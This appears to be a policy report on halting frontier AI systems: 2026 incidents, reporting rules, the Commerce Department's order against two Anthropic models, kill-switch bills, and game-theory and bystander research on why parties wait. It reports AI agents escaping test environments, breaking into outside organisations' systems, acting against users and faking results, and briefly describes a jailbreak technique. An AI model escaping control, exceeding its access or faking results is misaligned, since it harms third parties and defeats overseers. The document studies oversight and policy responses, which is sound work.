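In the Anthropic incident that the EU requested information about, a recent model gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organizations, according to Bot Mutiny. Mission Local reports that Meta's systems also got into outside organizations' live systems, and that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. It also reports that California's law didn't cover these incidents.

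The 2026 incidents don't appear to have met the developers' halting criteria. Anthropic has no capability threshold for cyber risk, and Meta's applies only to models that "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. But a company can still choose to halt a model that doesn't meet its criteria. On July 20, the day before it announced its role in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model, which had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Much less is known about what Anthropic and Meta stopped, if anything.

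The incidents are therefore better evidence of unmet reporting criteria than of refusals to halt. A California official said publicly that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold, and the Commission confirmed it had no formal report on RubyGems. OpenAI is not known to have refused any request to stop the agents. Once it understood what had happened, it halted more than any outside rule required.

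There are probably more incidents to learn from. METR had already documented 44 cases in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Proposals to widen incident reporting

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on how much the government and the public could learn about risk from an event. A developer would have to report a loss of control or the theft of a model even if nobody got hurt. They also suggest covering unexpected behavior, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures. The rules would extend to models that a company uses only internally, which are often its most capable and may run with fewer safeguards. An agency would have the power to refine the requirements by regulation, because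 the important events will change as the technology does. It could also investigate after a serious incident.

A rule about near misses could have required OpenAI to report before the breach began. Suppose the law had required a report within 72 hours whenever agents got around the barriers of a test environment. If that period had started with the findings of June 27, OpenAI would have had to report by June 30, eleven days before the attack on Hugging Face began. With California's ordinary 15 days, it would have had until July 12, when the attack was already under way.

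No state official could have ordered a halt in response to such a report. The duty to write one might still have helped, because on-call staff would have had to explain the message board to OpenAI's lawyers and senior managers. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand the message board's significance.

One objection to a broad reporting rule is that it would produce too many reports. AI agents often try to cheat on difficult tasks, and OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If every agent that used the message board had counted as a separate incident, OpenAI would have had to file about 1,200 reports, and officials could easily have missed the one that mattered. A broad rule could also penalize careful companies, since a developer that tests its models more thoroughly will find more to report. Similarly, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge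 that their report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators, and that this concern influenced some of their decisions about what to publish.

Arnold and Llerena propose making most reports less urgent and less burdensome. Only the most severe incidents would need a rapid report, and during an emergency the company could send a brief notice first and the details later. Developers could report other events periodically, with some of the information anonymized and combined.

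A narrower legal trigger that counted only successful escapes and grouped related activity into one incident would also help. It would exclude an agent's failed attempt to reach the internet on May 8, but include the internet access in late May, the takeover of the software service in June, the renewed internet access on July 8 and the attack on Hugging Face. That's about four reports in two months, which a company of OpenAI's size could easily manage.

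Some of the law's supporters and former opponents now agree that it needs to change. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong. He later told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a kill switch. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but have since called for strengthening the current law.

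METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It thinks those researchers should be able to run the models involved, which a halt can prevent. After OpenAI locked away the prototype, Wijk and colleagues couldn't test it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. A rule that requires a developer to shut down a dangerous model should therefore specify who may run it afterward, and under what security, to find out what went wrong.

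## What a government must show before ordering a halt

No government ordered OpenAI to stop its agents in July 2026, but a month earlier the US Commerce Department had forced two of Anthropic's models offline over an alleged weakness in their safeguards, although there were no known victims. This is the clearest case so far of a government taking frontier models away from the public, and no published standard specified what the department had to prove.

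### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable was open to the public and had strong filters against misuse. Mythos had fewer filters and went only to a small group of trusted organizations that use it to protect software. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic employees. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it shut off both models for everyone.

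Lutnick relied on export controls, the laws that restrict sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. He said there was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic would need a license to give any foreigner access and could face criminal and civil penalties if it didn't comply. But News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary, which left a legal conclusion without supporting facts.

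In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model past its filters. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Amazon researchers had found it, and in one case they also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

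David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and imposed export controls only after the company refused. Anthropic said the jailbreak had turned up a few minor, known flaws. It later gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could write the same demonstration attack.

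Security specialists supported Anthropic on this point. In a letter that the Miami Herald quoted, they wrote that the two models weren't uniquely capable of finding flaws and turning them into attacks. One of them, Joshua Saxe, thought Mythos was almost certainly the best model for finding security bugs, but only by a small margin.

The public technical evidence therefore favors Anthropic, although Anthropic produced much of it. But Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assesses models. Outsiders would need to see the department's evaluation to judge whether the danger justified the halt.

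### Why Anthropic's criteria and the government's diverged

Anthropic's own framework has no cyber threshold, and nothing in it required a halt. The company also argued that its safeguards made Fable's risks comparable to those of models already on the market.

The export rule, by contrast, concerns who might use a model. A foreign intelligence agency could use Fable to sort intercepted messages without asking it to hack anything, so even perfect cyber filters wouldn't remove the risk that Lutnick named.

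However, the way the order ended suggests that the jailbreak worried officials more than the stated ground did. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned to users around the world on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it didn't claim to be any better at detecting foreign intelligence agents among Fable's users.

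Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and commit staff and computing power to joint research. The new filter blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, the jailbreak was a weak reason to take the model away from everybody.

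With the partial restoration, Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the license requirements "should circumstances change" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He didn't tie that right to any particular test result, so Anthropic had little way of predicting another halt.

### The criticism that the order had no standard

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) calls the order a "standardless export letter based on contested technical facts", but thinks the government had a plausible legal basis for it. The Commerce Department can privately tell a single company that it needs an export license, through what officials call an "is informed" letter, without first proposing a public rule. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to limit access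 to an AI model.

Export controls are an awkward fit because people who use Fable over the internet never receive its weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. The government could argue that some of the model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. But a ban on all foreign access also blocks harmless answers such as recipes and homework help. Rozenshtein argues that to justify the ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop the dangerous answers. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it.

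In a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four House members asked for the missing standard. They thought the likely rule was one covering an unacceptable risk of "military intelligence end use", and asked what facts supported a finding of that risk. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what criteria would end the restriction. Two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, have sponsored AI safety bills, so they don't oppose regulation in general.

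Without a standard, the government also had trouble answering suspicions of favoritism. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* argues that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat, the steps needed to remove it and how likely other models were to face the same treatment.

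Anthropic objected to the level of proof. It believes nobody can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, so a rule that one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

### The case for discretion

A government may have to order a halt before it can explain why. Writing a public rule can take months, while an attacker can use a working jailbreak within minutes. Officials may also hold evidence they can't safely publish, such as intelligence about a foreign agency or the exact wording of the jailbreak. And any list of dangerous capabilities will leave out some that nobody has thought of yet.

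Kessler defended the order partly on these grounds. He told the committee that "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the same review by other departments as license applications, and that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". He also thought the order set a useful example, because companies now know that Commerce can limit their models if they don't cooperate with the voluntary testing program in President Trump's June executive order.

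The need for speed is a good argument for the first few days of the order, but a weaker one for the third week, by which time Commerce could have given Anthropic its full reasons in confidence. The order's value as an example is more doubtful, because a company that can't tell what would trigger an order may hold back a safe model to avoid one. Discretion can also slow repairs to the model. Rozenshtein points out that a ban on foreign nationals might keep some of Anthropic's own researchers from working on the model whose weaknesses worried the government.

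### Anthropic's draft: persuade a judge first

On June 10, two days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic had itself published a framework that would let the government block or delay models that pose catastrophic risks. Quartz (2026) lists the four risks as biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control and AI-accelerated AI development.

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to be more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, much as in California's law. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or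 a model escaping its developer's control.

An independent evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it to Commerce, which would then have to ask a federal court to block the model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. In most disputes over technical regulation, judges give an agency's expertise at least some weight. Under this bill, a judge with no background in AI would have to settle the kind of argument that Anthropic and Sacks had in June.

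The judge would also have to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model running. In practice Commerce would raise that harm, since it has to prove the danger to win. But a judge could easily give too much weight to the harm of a halt if that is the only harm the law names.

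If the draft had been law in June, Commerce would probably have lost. It would have needed to show that Fable was about to contribute to a disaster, but the public evidence concerned flaws that other models could also find. The draft would have prevented what looks like a mistaken halt, but its requirements would also slow down a justified one.

The draft would also bar every other agency from suspending a model, and Hashim reads it as stopping state legislatures and courts from doing so on grounds of catastrophic risk. In June, Anthropic (2026) had instead wanted courts to interpret any override of state law narrowly. After the draft drew criticism, the company told lawmakers that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that part.

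### Other bills in Congress

The main AI safety bill already before Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Both the bill and Anthropic's draft require outside evaluators to assess developers for catastrophic risk, but only the bill sets standards for those evaluators and requires them to have licenses. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Licensed evaluators would give officials better evidence about when to halt a model, although the bill lets the government intervene only in large events.

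Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach. It would let the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, order developers to install controls to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, according to an opinion piece in CyberScoop. Installing these controls would make a halt faster, but someone would still have to decide when to use them.

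The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to a November 2026 article in Reason. Officials wouldn't have to show that a particular model was about to hurt anyone, because Congress would already have decided that the whole category was too dangerous. A developer could still argue that its model lacked the listed traits. Reason objects that the ban would cover AI that people already use.

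Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune have been preparing another bill. Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", according to Semafor. If that is its whole scope, it wouldn't cover the hacking abilities that prompted the June order.

### California: officials act first

California's recommendations of November 18, 2026 include an emergency shutdown power that would let state officials stop systems they "deem dangerous", according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters report carried by Lost Coast Outpost. Officials would decide first, and a developer that disagreed would probably have to go to court after the shutdown.

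The recommendations would also let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) describes this as a cap on both developing and using the technique. The cap depends on what a company is doing, so the state could presumably enforce it without waiting for an emergency.

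Under Gavin Newsom's plan, developers would have 48 hours to report most safety incidents to officials, instead of the current 15 days, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). The plan describes several layers of intervention instead of a single on-off switch, so an order could be narrower than a complete shutdown.

California can already sue a developer. In the same week, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public. But he filed the lawsuit four months after the breach, when no agents were left to stop.

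The table compares the June order with the three proposals that differ most from one another.

| Test | Harm level | Imminence | What officials must show | Who decides | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export order | "Unacceptable" risk of use by foreign military intelligence | Not part of the stated ground | The department's own evaluation | Commerce Secretary | None before the halt |
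| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one of three sources | Required | A case that persuades a judge who owes the department no deference | Federal judge | Before the halt |
| California's recommendations | An emergency | Implied by "emergency" | That a system is dangerous, in officials' judgment | State officials | Probably after the halt |
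| Sanders-Casar bill | None; the ban depends on the system's traits | Not required | That the system is superintelligent or has a listed trait | Congress, in advance | Probably after, when the government enforces the ban |

### One jailbreak under each test

Suppose a developer releases a model, and ten days later an outside evaluator finds a jailbreak that lets ordinary users obtain working attacks on the software that runs an electricity grid. Nobody has used the jailbreak in an attack yet, but the developer needs 20 days to fix it. The evaluator thinks there's a 5 percent chance that somebody will use it in that time to cause a blackout costing $2 billion. The developer puts the chance at 0.5 percent, because other models can already do most of the work of developing such an attack.

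Under the export rule, Commerce could send a letter the same day. It would have to find an unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence, but it wouldn't have to settle the argument between 5 percent and 0.5 percent, or publish its evidence. If the developer couldn't tell foreign users from Americans, everybody would lose access.

Under Anthropic's draft, a $2 billion cyberattack would clearly be large enough, so the dispute would be about whether the harm was imminent. If "imminent" means the harm could come soon, the jailbreak qualifies. If it means the harm will probably come soon, even the evaluator's 5 percent estimate is far too low. The evaluator could take up to three days to report, Commerce would need time to prepare its case, and the model would stay online until the judge ruled.

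The FRONTIER Act would give officials a licensed evaluator's findings, which they could trust more. It's less clear that they could act on those findings before a blackout, because their power to intervene would be narrow. If CISA had used its powers under the AI Kill Switch Act, the developer would already have a way to slow the model or shut it down.

California officials could order an immediate shutdown if they considered the jailbreak an emergency. They might also be able to order a narrower measure, such as blocking all requests about industrial control software until the fix was ready.

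Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the ban would depend on whether the model had one of the listed traits, regardless of the jailbreak. The developer should never have released a model with such a trait, but the ban wouldn't cover one without any, however easily users could attack the grid. The separate pause on advanced development might have kept the developer from building the model at all.

### Stopping too late and stopping wrongly

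The cost of each kind of mistake can be estimated in the same example. A halt is worth its cost if

probability of the harm × size of the harm > cost of the halt

If the model is worth $4 million a day to its users, a 20-day halt costs $80 million. The evaluator estimates a 5 percent chance of $2 billion in harm, which is an expected harm of $100 million, so the halt is worthwhile. By the developer's estimate, the expected harm is only $10 million, and the halt wastes $70 million. The halt breaks even at a probability of 4 percent. Experts would struggle to tell 3 percent from 5 percent for an attack that has never happened, so the result depends heavily on whose estimate the law accepts.

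The same numbers can help decide whether a court should review a halt before or after it takes effect. Suppose a judge needs five days. If the evaluator is right and the risk is spread evenly, leaving the model running for those five days costs $25 million in expected harm. If the developer is right, halting the model first costs its users nearly as much, $20 million. But if the possible blackout would cost $40 billion, waiting five days costs $500 million in expected harm, while a mistaken halt still costs $20 million. Review before a halt therefore makes sense for moderate harms, but becomes hard to defend as the possible harm grows.

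This is why Anthropic's draft seems to have the order of court ruling and halt backward. It allows a halt only for the largest and most urgent dangers, where delay does the most harm, but requires a court ruling before anyone can act.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who triggers a kill switch, what it shuts off and when its use is justified. The June order illustrates all three problems. Lutnick acted without a formal review by other departments, a ban on foreigners cut off Americans too, and the justification is still in dispute.

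A badly protected kill switch would be dangerous because an attacker who gained control of it could shut down a model that hospitals or security teams were relying on. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) goes further and argues that the switch itself would lead to disaster, but that is hard to accept as a general claim.

Supporters reply that the danger is no longer hypothetical. In *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), Lieu points out that the Hugging Face breach would have been a felony if a person had carried it out. Governor Newsom focuses on who decides, and compares leaving safety to the companies with trusting "the fox to guard the henhouse".

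Parag Amin, a lawyer who spoke to Newsweek, compares a required kill switch to a required fire extinguisher. The comparison works well for a duty to install the switch but less well for the power to use it, because anyone may use a fire extinguisher, and a false alarm makes little more than a mess. Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so a mistaken halt could disrupt service for many users.

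Better drafting could answer several of these objections, which are mostly about badly written powers. A statute could let officials halt a model at once for 72 hours, require them to give the developer their evidence in confidence, and end the halt automatically unless a judge extended it. In the example, a mistaken order would then cost users $12 million instead of $80 million. Officials would also have to confirm that the halt had worked, a step Feldgoise and colleagues recommend to policymakers. Confirming this would be fairly easy for a model like Fable, which runs on servers its developer controls or can identify, but much harder for one whose weights anyone can download.

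## How vague and mismatched criteria lead each party to wait

A party able to halt an AI system may defer, that is, hold back because it judges its own criterion unmet or expects another party to act. Deferral can happen because the parties' criteria measure different things and leave some cases uncovered, or because a vague criterion lets the party that stands to lose from a halt read it in its own favor. It can also happen when everyone agrees that somebody should act but waits for somebody else to do it. The public record of the 2026 incidents is too thin to show whether any of these causes kept a party from acting, so most of the evidence comes from game theory and experiments on people.

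### A gap between three criteria

Suppose a freight company uses an AI agent to manage its deliveries. To meet a performance target, the agent breaks into the booking systems of four rival firms and cancels thousands of shipments, causing $20 million in damage. Nobody gets hurt, the agent doesn't hide its actions, and the cloud host's own systems keep working normally. The developer had already rated the model's cyber capability High and judged its safeguards adequate.

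The table shows how this event would be treated under a framework like OpenAI's, a cloud contract that lets the host suspend service only to protect its platform or obey a binding order, and California's current law.

| Party | What its criterion concerns | How the event compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses | The damage is thousands of times smaller, and the developer considers its safeguards adequate | No halt required |
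| Host | Danger to its own platform, or a binding order | Neither | No right to suspend |
| State | Injury, deception of the developer, or a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage | No injury or deception, and 2 percent of the dollar figure | No report due |

All three parties could reach these conclusions in good faith. Ten similar incidents in a year would cause $200 million in total damage, but each would still fall short of every criterion. The break-ins are evidence that the safeguards were weaker than the developer thought, but no set amount of damage would force the developer to reconsider.

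The size of the gap depends on the contract and the country. AWS's standard terms would let it suspend the customer because the agent was a security risk to third parties. In the EU, the incident might count as serious harm to property, which the developer would have to report. But AWS would have no duty to suspend the customer, and a report wouldn't stop the agent.

Because the criteria are mismatched, more exact wording wouldn't close this gap. California would have to lower its threshold from $1 billion to $20 million to cover this event. Legislators might reasonably refuse, since the lower threshold would also cover many smaller accidents.

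The parties can also mislead one another unintentionally. If the host sees that the developer has left the agent running and that the state hasn't objected, it may infer that the incident isn't serious. But the developer and the state have only concluded that their own criteria are unmet, without judging whether anyone should stop the agent.

### Rules, standards and convenient readings

A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing in *Rules versus Standards*, an economic analysis of law. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while judges decide what a standard requires after people act. Rules usually take more work to write because somebody has to determine the right limit in advance. Standards take more work to follow and enforce because drivers and judges have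 to determine the limit for themselves. People are more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily find out what it requires.

By this reasoning, a standard suits rare and varied events, since legislators could spend years setting exact limits for situations that never arise. Rules can also cover too much or too little. If a rule required a halt whenever a model caused $10 million in damage, it would stop a model that made an expensive accounting error but not one that had almost helped someone release a pathogen. So wording like OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk is defensible.

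However, a standard works only if somebody eventually decides what it required. A driver who misjudges a reasonable speed may have to explain the mistake to a judge, but a developer may never have to justify how it assessed its own safeguards, even if it was wrong. California's attorney general could sue the developer, but probably too late to prevent the harm.

In the earlier example of a jailbreak that could lead to a $2 billion blackout, halting was worthwhile if the probability exceeded 4 percent. If specialists could say only that the probability was between 1 and 6 percent, a developer that preferred to keep the model running could choose 2 percent without saying anything demonstrably false. Even at 6 percent, the developer might not want to halt, because most of the damage would fall on other people. If it expected to pay for a tenth of the damage, it would bear only $12 million of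 the $120 million in expected harm.

People seem to take advantage of this kind of uncertainty. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber studied how people divide money with a stranger. In the version that Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes, a player could take $6 and leave a third person $1, or take $5 and leave them $5. Most players who decided alone chose the even split.

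The players became less generous when they could avoid learning how their choice would affect the other person, even though they could have found out for free. Larson and Capra (2009) repeated this part of the experiment under double-blind conditions in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* and confirmed the result. A developer can similarly put off a test whose result might require a halt.

In another variation, two players chose at the same time, and the third person got only $1 if both chose selfishly. Either player could guarantee the even split by giving up $1. Yet each was much more likely to be selfish than a player who decided alone, perhaps because nobody could blame either of them individually.

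These experiments show that people who behave well when their responsibility is clear may behave worse when they have an excuse. They involved a few dollars and no written criterion, so they don't show that companies misread their safety frameworks. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* adds that people can maintain biased beliefs much more easily when all their peers share them. If every large developer reads "sufficient" generously, none will look careless by comparison.

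### The volunteer's dilemma

Parties may also wait when they all agree that a system is dangerous. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) gives a simple model of this. Suppose *n* parties can each halt a system, and one halt is enough. A party that acts pays a cost *c*, such as lost revenue or the expense of a lawsuit. If nobody acts, every party loses a larger amount, *b*. Each party would therefore rather halt the system than suffer the disaster, but would prefer that another party do it.

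Let *q* be the probability that any one party holds back. A party that acts pays *c* for certain. A party that holds back loses *b* only if all the others hold back too, which happens with probability *q*<sup>*n*−1</sup>. If acting were the cheaper choice, everybody would act, and each party could then save money by leaving it to the others. If holding back were cheaper, nobody would act, and each party would do better by acting. The equilibrium is where the two choices cost the same:

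*c* = *b* × *q*<sup>*n*−1</sup>

Solving for *q* gives (*c*/*b*)<sup>1/(*n*−1)</sup>. All *n* parties hold back with probability *q*<sup>*n*</sup>, so

probability that nobody acts = (*c*/*b*)<sup>*n*/(*n*−1)</sup>

If a halt costs $10 million and a disaster would cost each party $20 million, *c*/*b* is 0.5. A party on its own always acts, because it pays $10 million to save $20 million. With two parties, each holds back half the time, and the chance that neither acts is 25 percent. With three, each holds back 71 percent of the time, and the chance that none of them acts rises to 35 percent.

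| Number of parties | Halt costs 10% of the loss | Halt costs 50% of the loss | Halt costs 80% of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 1% | 25% | 64% |
| 3 | 3% | 35% | 72% |
| 10 | 8% | 46% | 78% |

*Probability that nobody acts, according to the formula.*

The cost of halting affects the chance that nobody acts more than the number of parties does. If each of three parties could isolate a few machines for an hour instead of closing a whole service, and this cut the cost from 50 to 10 percent of the loss, that chance would fall from 35 to 3 percent.

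The formula depends on strong assumptions. The parties decide at the same time, without talking, and have identical costs and losses. Each can stop the system completely, knows that it's dangerous, and chooses at random with the same probability as the others. The model also has equilibria in which exactly one party acts and the rest correctly leave it to that party, but the parties need some way to settle which one acts.

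Real developers, hosts and regulators aren't identical. CoreWeave has an indemnity from OpenAI and almost no right to suspend OpenAI's service, so it might lose more by stopping an attack on an outside company than by letting the attack continue. For a host in that position, *c* is greater than *b*, so it has no reason to volunteer even if it's the only party that can act.

### How people play the game

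In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) tested the volunteer's dilemma on 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia, who played once in groups of different sizes. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one person volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 or €8.

At the lower cost, 67 percent of three-person groups had a volunteer, close to the 65 percent the formula predicts. At the higher cost, 41 percent did, compared with a predicted 28 percent. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, although the formula predicts that only about half would at the lower cost and fewer at the higher one.

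*An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) also found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups. Yet according to Kopányi-Peuker's review of earlier experiments, the larger groups in this study were more likely to have at least one volunteer. The formula therefore seems more reliable for a few parties than for many. A developer, one host and one regulator make a group of three, and the formula's predictions for groups of that size were fairly accurate at the lower cost.

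Some people would rather act than leave it to others. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave most members of a group a $10 bonus and asked who would give up part of it to help the one member who got nothing. When helping cost $1, they estimated that 22 percent of people preferred to be the one who helped, rising to 36 percent if the group would learn who had paid. When it cost $4, the figures were 15 and 19 percent. Public credit may therefore do more to encourage a company to halt a system when halting costs little than when it costs a lot.

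Groups that do find a volunteer may take a long time to do so. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that would benefit them all. About 84 percent of the groups succeeded, but in roughly two-thirds of those, nobody acted until the last moment. The delay did no harm in the experiment, but during a cyberattack it could let an agent reach many more computers.

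### Ambiguous emergencies

In the volunteer's dilemma, everybody knows that somebody needs to act, but in a real emergency people may be unsure. Psychologists have studied such situations since the 1960s. In an early experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, participants heard another person apparently having a seizure. Everyone who believed they were the only listener helped, compared with 62 percent of those who believed they were one of five.

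In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined 105 results from experiments with more than 7,700 participants. The presence of other people reduced helping by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, a modest effect that was weaker when the situation seemed dangerous. Fischer and colleagues think people recognize a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, which makes them more likely to help.

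An experiment described in The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, shows how large the difference can be. Participants saw a man start getting violent toward a woman. When the man was small and thin, 50 percent of participants who were alone went to help, but only 6 percent did when another supposed participant was with them. When he was large and looked dangerous, the figures were 44 and 40 percent.

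These rates are for individuals, but the victim needs only one person to help. Suppose two bystanders decide independently, each helping at the rate participants did when someone else was present. With the small attacker, the chance that at least one helps is 12 percent, compared with 50 percent for a single witness. With the large attacker, it is 64 percent, compared with 44 percent. An extra bystander therefore makes the victim less likely to get help when the danger looks minor and more likely when it looks serious.

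*Helping as a Function of Number of Bystanders and Ambiguity of Emergency* (Solomon, Solomon and Stone, 1978) tested the effect of ambiguity in one field study and three laboratory studies. People helped less when the emergency was more ambiguous, and the presence of others then discouraged them more. This is probably the best experimental reason to expect that vague halting criteria make each party more likely to wait. An agent probing an internal network could be a routine fault or the start of an attack, and several teams may each see only part of the evidence.

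Evidence from outside the laboratory is more encouraging. Skeptoid, a podcast, quotes a study of video recordings of aggressive public conflicts in several countries. Bystanders usually intervened, and help was more likely when more people were present. Street fights are easy to recognize, so this fits the finding that the presence of others discourages helping less when the danger is obvious. The study is weaker evidence about dangers that only a specialist could spot.

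### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Some dangers can be averted only if several parties act together. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, divided 400 students into groups of ten and had them buy chips for a common pool. If a group bought too few, each member lost €15 on average. A student could buy up to ten chips for €0.10 each and up to ten more for €1 each, and every chip in the pool paid each member €0.05. The students could make nonbinding pledges before they bought.

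When the students knew they needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. All ten groups avoided it when they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, groups contributed about half as much as they did with a known threshold, and all 20 suffered the loss.

An uncertain threshold makes each contribution less valuable. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to its buyer, so the net cost is €0.95. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range 10 chips wide, one more chip cuts the chance of the €15 loss by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. If the range is 20 chips wide, the chip is worth only €0.75, and a selfish player won't buy it. The benefit equals the net cost when the range is 15 / 0.95, or about 15.8, chips wide.

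Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 500 students, apparently including 200 from the first experiment. When the threshold could lie anywhere from 145 to 155 chips, four of ten groups avoided the loss for certain, and the rest had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding it. When the range was 140 to 160, no group avoided it. With an exact threshold, 98 percent of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but only 18 percent did when the range was 100 to 200.

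*Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports a similar experiment, in which every group that knew the threshold succeeded. Uncertainty did the most harm when players didn't know how likely each possible threshold was. AI is probably closer to that case, because experts can't agree on the odds that disaster becomes likely at a particular level of capability. Groups did better when members showed early that they were willing to contribute.

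Barrett and Dannenberg's game is more like several developers agreeing to slow down together than one developer shutting off a runaway agent. It also concerns a threshold set by nature, whereas developers could all agree to pause at the same test score without knowing whether the danger began there. A developer that went slightly past that score might suffer no harm, so fear of crossing a known threshold couldn't keep developers to the agreement as it kept players to theirs in the experiment. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend enforcement in such cases and cite the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly through trade restrictions.

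### Students, companies and agencies

There are good reasons to doubt that a company would behave like a student with €10. Companies have lawyers, written procedures and incident response staff. They can phone one another and expect to deal with the same hosts and officials for years, so a reputation for ignoring danger could hurt them. Fischer and colleagues found a weaker bystander effect when the bystanders weren't strangers, and developers and their hosts know each other well.

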